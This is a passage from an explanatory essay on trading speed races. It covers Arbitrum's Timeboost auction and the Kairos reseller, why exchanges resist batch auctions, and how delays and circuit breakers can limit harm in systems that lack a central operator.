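In February 2026 the two firms largely stopped bidding against each other and began buying fast access from Kairos, a reseller that bids in the auctions and lets customers pay as they go. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) found that the price paid in the auctions fell from 62.7% of the top bid to 14.8%. Traders' estimated profits stayed about the same. Arbitrum raised its minimum price, but nobody bid, and it lowered the price again a week later.

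If Kairos had made the fast lane more useful, it would probably have attracted new customers and raised total profits. Öz and colleagues found little sign of either, and think weaker competition between the two main firms is the best explanation. They found no evidence of an agreement between the firms. Payments to Kairos were mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell who kept the money that Arbitrum lost.

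Timeboost partly reduces the incentive to compete on speed. A firm that holds the fast lane has a 200-millisecond lead, so it gains little by cutting another five microseconds from its latency. But a few firms can still profit from being first. Timeboost also has nothing that would limit damage in a crash.

### Why exchanges don't act alone

An exchange that removes the reward for speed may lose money. Exchanges sell fast connections and space beside their machines, and these are worth much less if speed no longer wins. As an invented example, suppose an exchange earns $10 million a year from trading fees and $20 million from selling speed. If it switched to batch auctions, new customers might bring in another $5 million in fees, but it would lose most of the $20 million. Its owners would refuse even if investors saved $60 million. Capponi and Zhu cite research by Budish, Lee and Shim on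 this conflict of interest. One attraction of selling priority is that the exchange keeps some of the money.

An exchange that makes people wait for the next auction may also lose customers in a hurry to a rival that trades at once. Haldane described how easily trading moves between venues. The London Stock Exchange's share of British share trading fell from two-thirds in June 2008 to less than a third three years later. Trading in Asia was less divided among venues at the time, which may help explain why Taiwan could keep its auctions for so long. A regulator can prevent this movement within a country by applying the same rule to every venue, as American regulators did with price bands. But it can't bind foreign exchanges, and traders in currencies or cryptocurrencies can often move abroad.

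Races without a central exchange are even harder to slow. Batch auctions need someone to collect the orders, and Timeboost needs a sequencer to enforce the head start. Rival armies have no one to do either. Deliberate delays are easier to introduce because each owner can build one into its own system. A country could require its drones to wait a few seconds before returning fire, and a bank can install software updates a few hours after everyone else. But whoever waits may lose to someone who doesn't, and rivals may be unable to check whether the delay is still switched on. Johnson also asks what rules designers should build into driverless cars and drones to help them cope with network delays, but that is a different problem because those delays are accidental.

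Circuit breakers adapt best to systems with no central operator, because a company can install one without anybody's agreement. Knight Capital, for example, could have set its router to shut off automatically when its losses passed a limit. Staged release works similarly, since a software company can stop sending out an update after it crashes the first few machines. The off switches that officials have proposed for AI agents could also work inside a single firm. Such limits protect the firms that use them even if no rival adopts them, so firms are less likely to drop them under competitive pressure.

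Trading firms that each pause for good reasons can still do harm together. In the Flash Crash, many firms paused, and investors had almost nobody left to trade with. An exchange can halt buyers and sellers at the same moment and reopen with an auction, but firms that decide separately when to stop may leave the market one at a time while everyone else's orders keep arriving.
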